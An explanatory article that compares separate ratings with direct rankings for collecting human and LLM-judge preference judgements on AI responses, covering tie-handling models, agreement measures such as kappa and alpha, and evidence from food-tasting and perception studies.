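# Rating each response or ranking them directly: collecting human preference judgements about model responses

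## Ratings, rankings and how their reliability is measured

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to judge the assistants' responses. An annotator (or "labeler") reads a prompt and one or more responses, then either scores each response or chooses between them. Most developers ask for a choice because they believe people compare more consistently than they score. Others argue that scoring responses separately and then comparing the scores can produce more reliable preferences, since annotators who have to choose will pick a winner even when neither response deserves to win.

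### Why developers collect judgements, and why they mostly ask for rankings

One use of preference judgements is to train language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict which response the contractors would prefer. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

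Preference judgements are also used to compare systems. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which was the main evidence that the training had worked. Some evaluations collect both ratings and rankings. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) tested a system that writes supportive replies to people in distress. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities and also ranked the replies overall.

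Direct ranking became the usual format early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. They chose comparisons because, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. When they tested both formats, comparisons worked much better for the robots, whose rewards varied widely in size, and neither format did consistently better on the Atari games. A program computed both the scores and the comparisons from each task's true reward, so the experiment does not settle which format works better with human annotators.

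Mathematical convenience helped too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, gives two reasons why pairwise comparisons remain common: they are simple, and they fit standard models of choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score r and the chance of a preference depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

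When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% probability, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% probability. Training raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, so annotators don't have to assign scores themselves. The basic model doesn't allow for ties, though extensions do. Ranking is also an efficient way to collect comparisons, because an annotator who ranks K responses supplies K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt.

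Papers still repeat the belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, often citing earlier work. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats it in its introduction and credits it to several widely used alignment methods. Developers still collect ratings, but according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they commonly train on rankings and keep the ratings as metadata. InstructGPT's contractors scored every response from 1 to 7 before ranking the set.

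### The formats

A pointwise rating is a score that an annotator gives to one response on a fixed scale, without comparing it to another. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, write it as a function a(x, y) that takes an instruction x and a response y and returns a whole number from 1 to 7. Their annotators scored overall quality. An accuracy rating is a narrower pointwise rating that scores only how factually correct the response is.

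A direct ranking orders two or more responses. Ranking two responses is a pairwise comparison, for which Bansal and colleagues allow three values: response 1, response 2, or equal. "Equal" records a tie, which economists call indifference. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) uses the economists' notation, in which X ≻ Y means that X is strictly preferred to Y and X ∼ Y means indifference.

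Some interfaces use a forced choice, which has no tie option, so the annotator must pick a winner. Lambert describes a five-point comparison scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no midpoint and therefore no ties. Both scales are direct rankings even though they use numbers, because each number describes a pair of responses.

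The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a set of human preference data, came close to forcing a choice. Annotators could call one response slightly better, better or much better, or declare that neither was valid. They could not rate two good responses as equal, and under the guidelines minor differences in clarity and formatting were enough for "slightly better".

An inferred preference comes from comparing two pointwise ratings. The response with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, applied this rule to human ratings from 1 to 5. They also recorded the size of the gap by subtracting A's rating from B's. Preferences can be inferred in the same way from the scores of an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human annotator. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*,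 a 2026 paper on AI caregivers, derives its judge's preference from the difference between two responses' average quality scores. Averages rarely match exactly, so anyone who infers preferences from them has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

Preferences inferred from one annotator's ratings are consistent with each other. If the scores put A above B and B above C, they also put A above C, whereas a person who compares each pair directly can still prefer C to A. The number of ratings also grows more slowly than the number of pairs as responses are added. Bansal and colleagues generated five responses to each instruction, which gives five responses to rate or ten pairs to compare.

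Asked who discovered penicillin, where and when, a model might answer "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital in London" or "It was at St Mary's Hospital, London, in 1928 that Alexander Fleming made his famous discovery of penicillin." Both answers are correct and contain the same facts. If the second gave the year as 1929, when Fleming published the finding, the error would be small and easy to miss.

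| Format | Both answers correct | Second answer gives 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratings from 1 to 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 4, or 5 and 5 if the annotator misses the error |
| Inferred preference | Tie | First answer wins, or a tie if the annotator misses the error |
| Direct ranking with a tie option | Tie, or a winner on style | First answer wins if the annotator knows or looks up the year |
| Forced choice | A winner, but not on accuracy | First answer wins, or a guess |

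The middle column supports rating responses separately, but the right-hand column shows a drawback. A rater who sees two different years side by side has a reason to check them, while a rater who sees only "1929" may find it plausible.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated judgements of the same item agree, whether they come from different annotators or from one annotator at different times. Validity is how far a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose ten annotators all prefer the less accurate answer, which says 1929, because "famous discovery" sounds more assured. Their judgements are perfectly reliable but not valid as a measure of accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

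A language model's labels can also be consistent without being accurate. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled the sections of 50 research papers twice. The model reproduced its own labels more closely than the humans reproduced theirs. The paper does not conclude from this that the model's labels were more accurate, because a model can repeat a systematic bias on every run.

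Measuring validity requires an outside standard. An encyclopedia can provide one for the penicillin question, but there is usually none for overall quality, so researchers measure reliability and hope that reliable judgements are also valid. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, a study of how positive or negative English words sound, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) argue explicitly that if independent annotations give similar scores, one can be confident that the scores capture the true values. That holds only if the annotators do not share a bias. It is safer to infer error from inconsistency, since a judge who compares the same two answers twice and picks a different one each time was wrong at least once, provided that one of them really is better.

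### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. How good these figures are depends on how often annotators would agree by chance. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time on a forced choice between two responses, but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

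Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the observed agreement. E is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept the same overall mix of labels but scattered them over the items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses, with these results:

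| | Second annotator: A better | Second annotator: tie | Second annotator: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A better | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| First annotator: tie | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| First annotator: B better | 5 | 4 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

They give the same label to 30 + 10 + 31 = 71 pairs, so P is 0.71. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. Kappa is therefore 0.35 / 0.64, or about 0.55. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two annotators.

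Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates, as "accurate" will if most responses are correct. Suppose two annotators each call 95 of 100 responses accurate and 5 inaccurate, but never flag the same response as inaccurate. They agree on 90 responses, but chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. Neither kappa nor plain agreement is therefore enough on its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites kappa's known problem with skewed labels as the reason for also reporting plain agreement for its human ratings, where all three annotators agreed 81% of the time.

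Ordinary kappa also counts all disagreements equally, which suits a rating scale poorly because scores of 4 and 5 are much closer to agreement than scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. With the quadratic weights that Dsouza and Kovatchev used, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

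Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of annotators, tolerates missing judgements, and lets the researcher set the distance between any two labels. In the table above, alpha is about 0.55 if all disagreements count equally. It rises to about 0.65 if a tie sits halfway between the two wins and the distances are squared, because most of the disagreements involve a tie and few are reversals. Dsouza and Kovatchev used alpha when they pooled four ordered labels per item, more than Cohen's kappa can handle.

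Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement, according to *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistent LLM judges are across repeated runs. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, had an alpha of 0.563 over three runs and gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Human judgements of AI responses also often fall below the threshold, and how far below depends on which pairs are judged. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care responses, and their agreement was 0.59 by alpha and 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa. Kappa was 0.78 for pairs that matched a strong system with a weak one and 0.43 for pairs from two strong systems. A format tested only on pairs of the first kind will look reliable whatever its merits, so a fair test of two formats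 has to use the same pairs for both.

Split-half reliability suits scores that average many judgements. The researcher randomly splits each item's judgements into two halves, computes a score from each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected twenty ratings on a nine-point scale for each of 3,207 words and phrases. They repeated the split 100 times and found an average correlation of 0.95.

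Test-retest agreement measures how often the same person gives the same answer when asked again later. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed workers 180 of the terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later, the same worker gave a different rating in 37% of cases. This is compatible with the 0.95, because averaging ten people's ratings cancels much of the noise in each one. The 37% is more informative for a developer who collects only one judgement per response, since there is nothing to average.

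Direct rankings of AI responses can also change when people repeat them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, and ten of them repeated the task three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

### Putting ratings and rankings on the same footing

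The two retest results, 63% of ratings unchanged and 68% of preferences unchanged, can't be meaningfully compared, because repeating an exact score on a nine-point scale is much harder than choosing the same side of a pair again. The studies also used different material, words in one and chatbot answers in the other.

The same problem arises in studies that used both formats. Bansal and colleagues report human agreement on ratings as an average gap of 1.08 points on the seven-point scale and human agreement on rankings as 62.7%, two measures that can't be compared directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that two annotators gave a response exactly the same score, out of five, only 35.7% of the time. When annotators ranked the same material directly, with "none" as a third option, they chose the same label 59% of the time. But when the researchers converted each annotator's two ratings into a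 win, a tie or a loss, agreement on the ratings side was 54%, which closed most of the gap.

Suppose one annotator scores two answers 5 and 3, and another scores them 4 and 2. None of their scores match, but both prefer the first answer by two points. The second annotator is simply harsher, and subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes that effect. Converting scores to preferences can also reveal a disagreement. If one person scores the answers 4 and 4 and another scores them 4 and 5, they agree on the first answer's score, but the first person has rated the answers as tied and the second prefers the second answer. The converted labels are the right ones to compare because the developer ultimately wants preferences.

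Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Strict agreement counts two judgements as agreeing only if they carry the same label. Soft agreement counts a tie as compatible with any label, so two judgements conflict only when one label is a win for A and the other is a win for B. Bansal and colleagues give half a point when exactly one of the two labels is a tie. For the same judgements on the 100 pairs in the table, agreement is 71% under the strict rule, 81% under the half-point rule and 91% under the soft rule.

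What counts as the same label can vary, even within one study. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) offered human annotators two kinds of tie and calculated agreement both with the two kinds kept separate and with them merged.

Soft agreement overstates the reliability of formats that produce many ties, because it never counts a tie as a conflict. An annotator who answered "tie" to everything would never conflict with anyone, but their answers would be useless. Strict agreement can understate reliability, because it penalizes an honest "about the same" as heavily as a reversed preference. The choice of measure can change which format appears more reliable. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, direct ranking is slightly ahead on strict agreement and slightly behind on soft agreement. A claim that one format is more reliable should therefore include the rule used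 for ties, and preferably a chance-corrected figure.

### The argument for inferring preferences from ratings

The case for separate ratings rests on four premises:

1. Direct rankings push annotators into arbitrary choices between responses that are equally good.
2. When an annotator gives two responses the same rating, the tie is usually real.
3. Judging each response separately keeps the annotator's attention on the stated criterion.
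4. Scores from separate judgements are comparable enough to subtract.

The pressure to choose is clearest when ties are not allowed, because annotators must then pick a winner even between two correct answers about penicillin. A tie option may not remove this pressure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators could answer "about the same", but those who had called one response slightly better preferred the same response again in only 17 of 29 repeats, compared with 34 of 46 for "much better". With so few repeats, the difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if some slight preferences were nearly random.

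Human annotators also tie less often when they compare directly. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), 19.5% of pairs tied when responses were scored separately from 1 to 5, and 8.5% tied under direct comparison, though agreement was higher with direct comparison. The extra ties could be pairs that annotators considered equal but felt pushed to separate when asked to compare them. They could also be real differences too small to show on a five-point scale, such as a wrong year that an annotator did not notice. The argument for separate rating holds only if the first case is more common, because otherwise separate rating avoids some invented winners but misses at least as many real ones.

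The premise about attention concerns distractor features, which are properties such as confident tone or length that sway the judge but are unrelated to the stated criterion. When two answers about penicillin contain identical facts, a person comparing them has little to go on except style. An annotator who scores one answer for accuracy has the facts in front of them and no second answer to contrast it with. If this premise is true, the first benefit of scoring answers separately is greater validity. Agreement between annotators could even fall, because a shared taste for confident prose is one reason people agree.

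Finally, subtracting one rating from another assumes that a 4 means the same thing each time, but some annotators score more generously than others. When annotators rated aesthetic quality separately for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. If different annotators score the two penicillin answers, the gap between the scores may reflect the annotators more than the answers. Giving both answers to the same person removes that problem, but that person's own standards can still drift. The word raters who changed their minds moved by 1.27 points on average, which is more than enough to turn a tie into a win.

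## How direct ranking turns equal responses into arbitrary preferences

Suppose an annotator compares two correct answers about penicillin and sees no difference in quality. The interface has no tie option, or it has one that the annotator avoids because choosing it feels like failing to answer. The annotator therefore picks one of the answers, perhaps the first, the longer, or one at random. The dataset records this choice the same way as a preference for a correct answer over a wrong one, so nobody who uses the data later can tell the two apart.

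### A worked example

Two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses and must choose one from each pair. In 60 pairs, one response is better, and each annotator picks it 90% of the time. In the other 40, the two responses are equally good, and the annotators choose at random.

In the 60 unequal pairs, the annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, or in about 49 pairs. In the 40 equal pairs they agree half the time, which adds 20 pairs and brings overall agreement to about 69%. If they had called every equal pair a tie, agreement would have been about 89%, even though they judged the unequal pairs no better.

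The 20 equal pairs with matching winners are a bigger problem than the 20 on which the annotators disagree, because they remain when a developer keeps only the pairs with matching verdicts. That leaves 69 pairs, and the winner is arbitrary in 20 of them. A third annotator only partly solves this. All three will name the same winner in 10 of the equal pairs and about 44 of the unequal ones, so nearly a fifth of the unanimous preferences are still arbitrary.

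If annotators share a habit for choosing between equal responses, their choices don't cancel out over many judgements as random ones would. If both annotators pick the longer response in 80% of the equal pairs, they agree on 68% of those pairs, and overall agreement rises to 76%. The preferences look more reliable only because the annotators share a bias. A habit of picking whichever response comes first has the same effect if both annotators see the responses in the same order. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator makes the choices from that habit random, but it doesn't remove the bias towards longer responses.

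### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for an annotator who sees no difference. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the model to ties. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences, so a judge will declare a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Their model keeps the hidden scores r and adds a tie parameter θ, which is at least 1:

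P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(r(B) − r(A)))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A preferred to B) × P(B preferred to A)

The threshold is the natural logarithm of θ. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues set θ to 3, a threshold of about 1.1, because they assumed that equal responses should tie half the time. When two responses have equal scores, each wins with probability 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, which leaves a 50% chance of a tie. A response that leads by 1 wins about 48% of the time and loses 11%, and one that leads by 2 wins about 71% and loses 4%.

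If the developer then removes the tie option, annotators must pick a winner even when they would have chosen a tie. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that annotators pick at random in these cases. With θ at 3, a response that leads by 1 then wins about 68% of forced choices, where Bradley–Terry would predict 73%. A developer who fits Bradley–Terry to those choices will estimate the lead as 0.77 instead of 1. If the assumption is right, arbitrary winners make real differences look smaller but never reverse them, and equal responses still come out equal on average. Liu and colleagues did not test the assumption on human annotators, and it is wrong if people break ties by length.

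### People who compare identical samples

Even when they can choose a tie, people often state a preference between equal options. The clearest evidence comes from food research, where experimenters can serve two identical samples and know that a tie is the right answer. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes such tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When people compared identical potato chips and the response sheet had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it, wherever it appeared on the sheet. Offering two or three "no preference" options raised the share choosing one of them to as much as 60%.

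How often people report a preference between identical products varies between countries. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) served participants identical grapefruit juices, and 24% of American and 9% of Japanese participants reported no preference. Participants showed no clear tendency to pick the first sample, so position does not explain their choices. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) call it well established that people report preferences between identical products. They discuss using the typical response to identical products, which they call an "identicality norm", as a baseline for judging preferences between different products. AI developers could estimate a similar baseline with pairs of paraphrased responses.

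Part of the cause seems to be that the question implies a difference, a kind of cue psychologists call a demand characteristic. One remedy is to keep only the consumers who report no preference between identical samples, but according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, that often leaves just 20–35% of participants. With instructions and questions that reversed the demand, 80–90% remained. This suggests that a developer could remove much of the pressure to choose by rewording the question, without switching to ratings.

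Using ratings instead reduces these arbitrary preferences, though perhaps not by much. Jeon and colleagues found more ties between identical samples when they inferred preferences from ratings of liking, but warned that there are logical objections to doing so. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compared direct preference questions with a nine-point and a six-point scale, using chips, orange juice and cookies. Most people reported a preference between identical samples. The scales produced fewer of these false preferences than the direct question, but the difference tended to be slight. The six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its having fewer categories. However, a scale with fewer categories also produces more ties when the samples differ.

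These experiments are unusually good evidence for the premise because they test human judges on cases with a known answer. They may still exaggerate the problem for text, since two sips of the same juice can taste different and a taster cannot compare them side by side, as a reader can with two responses.

### Does a tie option make preferences more reliable?

In perceptual tasks, too, people guess when they could decline to choose. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, paid 113 people according to the length of the line they picked from each pair. For the hardest pair, which differed by one pixel in 240, participants who had to choose were right 49.7% of the time. When they could let a computer flip a coin, they did so in only 105 of 565 trials, and one person did so on all five attempts. The experimenters had told participants that one line was always longer,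 which probably discouraged them from using the coin flip.

Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) report a benefit from a "not sure" option in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*. Their analysis covered 235 people who judged which of two images contained more dots, both with and without the option. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. The rank correlation between the share of correct answers and the true difference was 0.87 with the option and 0.83 under forced choice. Participants also reported slightly lower mental demand with the option, but not a lower overall workload. The paper also cites an earlier study of hearing-aid preferences in which test-retest reliability was higher when listeners could decline to choose.

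People who decline to choose sometimes know a little, and forced choice captures that knowledge along with many guesses. In Duffy and Smith's experiment, people picked the longer line 5,167 times under forced choice. With the coin flip available, they picked it 4,708 times and declined 842 times. If the option changed nothing else, forcing those 842 choices would have yielded 459 correct answers, or 55%, which is hardly better than chance. The same calculation for the dots gives 65%.

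A simulation in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) shows the same trade-off. When simulated observers could answer "no preference" for differences below a threshold, the confidence intervals narrowed, but the estimated differences were too small because the observers left some real differences unreported.

Crowd workers who judged web pages agreed with each other much less when they could declare ties. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) asked workers which of two pages was more relevant to a search query. Fleiss' kappa was 0.498 when workers had to choose a page and 0.253 when they could declare a tie. It was 0.170 when they graded the relevance of each page separately. With ties allowed, most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was big enough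 to count, and kappa was only 0.073 for whether workers had called a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, each worker would have a different threshold θ for calling a tie.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators comparing aesthetic quality also differed widely in how often they declared ties, from 0% to 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties obscure real distinctions. But if most annotators avoid ties, anyone who declares one will disagree with the consensus, even when a tie is correct.

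The worked example shows why a tie option can reduce agreement even when it improves the data. The table covers the 40 equal pairs and assumes that annotators who do not call a tie pick a winner at random.

| How often each annotator calls an equal pair a tie | Both say tie | Both pick the same winner | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (forced choice) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 26.6 |
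| 50% | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 32.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

If each annotator calls 30% of the equal pairs ties, the rate among the people who tasted potato chips, two annotators agree on about 13 of those pairs, down from 20 under forced choice. But they pick the same arbitrary winner half as often. Their agreement on equal pairs exceeds the forced-choice level only when each annotator calls more than two-thirds of them ties.

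This can't explain all of Hui and Berberich's result. In the worked example, kappa stays at about 0.38 whether annotators never call ties or call them for 30% of the equal pairs. Hui and Berberich's workers also missed real differences. Their pooled verdict was a tie for nearly a third of the pairs whose two items expert assessors had graded differently.

Whether forced choice was more accurate depends on how one scores the 216 of 792 pairs that the experts had graded equally. If every forced winner in those pairs counts as an error, Cohen's kappa with the experts is 0.358 for forced choice and 0.419 when ties were allowed. Hui and Berberich instead assumed that each of these pairs had an unknown better page and that workers found it half the time, which raised the forced-choice figure to 0.530. If the pages are in fact equal, that assumption counts lucky guesses as correct.

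There is some reason to think that the workers' choices between equally graded pages were not all arbitrary. A kappa of 0.498 on a two-way choice means that two workers agreed on about 75% of pairs. If they had chosen at random between equally graded pages, they would have needed to agree on about 84% of the other pairs to reach that figure. But their pooled choices matched the experts on only 81% of those other pairs, and two people who are each right 81% of the time and make independent errors agree on only 69%. The workers must have shared either some mistakes or some preferences that the experts' grades did not capture.

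### Comparisons of AI responses

People who compare chatbots choose ties more often when the models are closely matched. In Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two models, the median tie rate is 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% across closely matched pairs, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the other votes were arbitrary, because two models can win equally often while giving answers of very different quality.

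In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges, rather than people, on pairs of answers for which a tie was the correct verdict. GPT-4 wrote answers that had to follow three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and automatic checks confirmed that they did. GPT-4 then rewrote the answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, while still following the instructions. Four LLM judges assessed only how well each answer followed the instructions. In direct comparisons, the prompt explicitly allowed a tie.

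| LLM judge | Pairs with identical scores from 1 to 7 | Pairs called a tie in direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The gap is enormous, and it is as clear in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The test favours ratings in one respect, because every answer fully complied and a judge that gave everything top marks would have tied every pair. But in a separate test, the two larger judges' scores distinguished compliant answers from flawed ones, so leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The style differences gave the judges an irrelevant reason to prefer one answer, and the experiment did not test pairs that also matched in style.

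An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on identical input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. For 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first in 21 of the 29 pairs.

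The same models also scored each answer separately 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that LLM judges often pick a winner when their own scores give little evidence of a difference.

That conclusion fits the unstable pairs better than the stable ones. For about a third of the pairs, a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times, which would almost never happen if it were choosing at random. In those cases the judge was responding either to a real difference that its scores barely reflected or to an irrelevant feature such as style. The scores left little room for differences anyway, because the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also found no significant difference between the two sets' scores across all 29 questions. But there could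 still be clear differences on individual questions that cancel out overall.

### Weak preferences and missing preferences

Human annotators are also inconsistent, which makes it hard to tell a weak preference from no preference at all. In the retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 58.6% of their slight preferences, compared with 73.9% of their strong ones. The lower figure would fit annotators who leaned one way on every slight preference but followed that leaning only 71% of the time. It would also fit if nearly two-thirds of the slight preferences were coin flips and the rest were as stable as the strong ones. The 29 repeats are too few to rule out that all the slight preferences were random. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences.

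Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this distinction matters for training. An annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. A non-attitude carries no information about what the person values. Between the two are preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and these may change with the wording or order.

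Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same question again later, in different words or in a different order, and giving less weight to answers that change. They accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They are most concerned about questions of values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

Their argument also applies to ratings, which are the source of their own evidence. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also cite the classic finding that people may choose A over B directly yet rate B higher. Preferences inferred from ratings can therefore depend on how the question is asked just as much as direct rankings do.

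### A rating is also a forced choice

An annotator who gives a score has to choose one point on the scale, even if several seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when an item has more than one correct rating, for instance because the criterion is ambiguous. The recorded score then depends partly on how the annotator chooses among the reasonable options. The paper's framework treats this separately from carelessness and from real disagreement between annotators.

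Rating answers separately also produces arbitrary winners. Suppose an annotator scores two equally good answers, thinks 4 and 5 are both fair for each, and picks between the two scores at random each time. The scores match half the time, and each answer wins a quarter of the time, as in the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3. If three scores seem equally fair, the answers tie only a third of the time.

Rating each response separately can still produce fewer arbitrary preferences. In the worked example, two annotators who both waver between 4 and 5 would agree on an arbitrary winner in 5 of the 40 equal pairs, compared with 20 under forced choice. This advantage depends on a coarse scale and on annotators' reluctance to declare ties directly. If the same annotators called half the equal pairs ties when comparing them, direct ranking would also produce only 5.

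Finer scales make inferred ties rarer. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests AI systems that turn scientific figures into editable PowerPoint slides. Human annotators clearly preferred one submission in only 2,990 of 4,270 comparisons, but an automated judge rarely gave two submissions the same score. When only equal scores counted as ties, the judge agreed with the human verdicts 51.2% of the time. Agreement rose only to 52.6% when gaps of up to 2 points counted as ties, and was 50.9% with a margin of 5 points. Tripathi and colleagues' high tie rates presumably come from whole-number scores, because the other method they describe, which averages the possible scores by their probability, would almost never give two answers exactly the same score.

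Guerdan and colleagues consider letting annotators mark every option they find reasonable. An annotator who marked both 4 and 5 for each answer would then neither create an arbitrary winner nor have to declare a tie.

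## When equal ratings hide a real difference

Equal scores can hide a difference that the annotator would have noticed by comparing the two responses directly. The case for separate ratings depends on ties usually being real. For example, if two answers about penicillin both score 4 out of 5 for accuracy, they should be about equally accurate, and someone comparing them directly should have no good reason to call either more accurate.

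### What a tie can mean

| Meaning | Example with two answers about penicillin |
|---|---|
| Equally good | Both name Fleming, 1928 and St Mary's Hospital |
| Equally bad | Both credit Louis Pasteur |
| Too close to tell | Both explain the discovery well, and the annotator can't decide which is clearer |
| Better in different respects | One has the right year and the wrong hospital, the other the reverse |
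| Rounded to the same score | One has the wrong year, the other has the wrong year and the wrong hospital, and both score 2 |

Only ratings produce ties by rounding. Other kinds of tie can occur in either format, and a plain "tie" button records them all the same way. Ratings at least distinguish two excellent answers, both scored 5, from two bad ones, both scored 1. This matters because a developer might train a model on either of the excellent answers, but not on either of the bad ones.

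Annotation guides also differ on what counts as a tie. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) had people compare AI-written ideas for images, one quality at a time. They could choose a tie if the responses were similarly strong or similarly weak, or if the responses' advantages cancelled out. They could not use a tie to express uncertainty when one response had a clear advantage. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), "tie" means the responses are equally good, and a separate label covers "both bad / cannot judge". That label separates good pairs from bad ones, but it combines answers the annotator knows are wrong with answers the annotator can't assess.

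### How rounding produces ties

Suppose two responses have true qualities of 3.6 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. An annotator who judges both perfectly still has to give each a whole number, so both get a 4 and the inferred preference is a tie. Responses with qualities of 4.4 and 4.6 get a 4 and a 5, although they are much closer together. If the true gap is d points, with d less than 1, and the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the chance of equal scores is 1 − d. A gap of 0.2 produces a tie 80% of the time, and a gap of 0.8 does so only 20% of the time.

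Responses of different quality can receive the same rating. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of human ratings, uses a scale from 0 to 4 for correctness. A score of 2 means that the response mixes correct and incorrect information, so an answer with one wrong date and an answer with several errors could both score 2.

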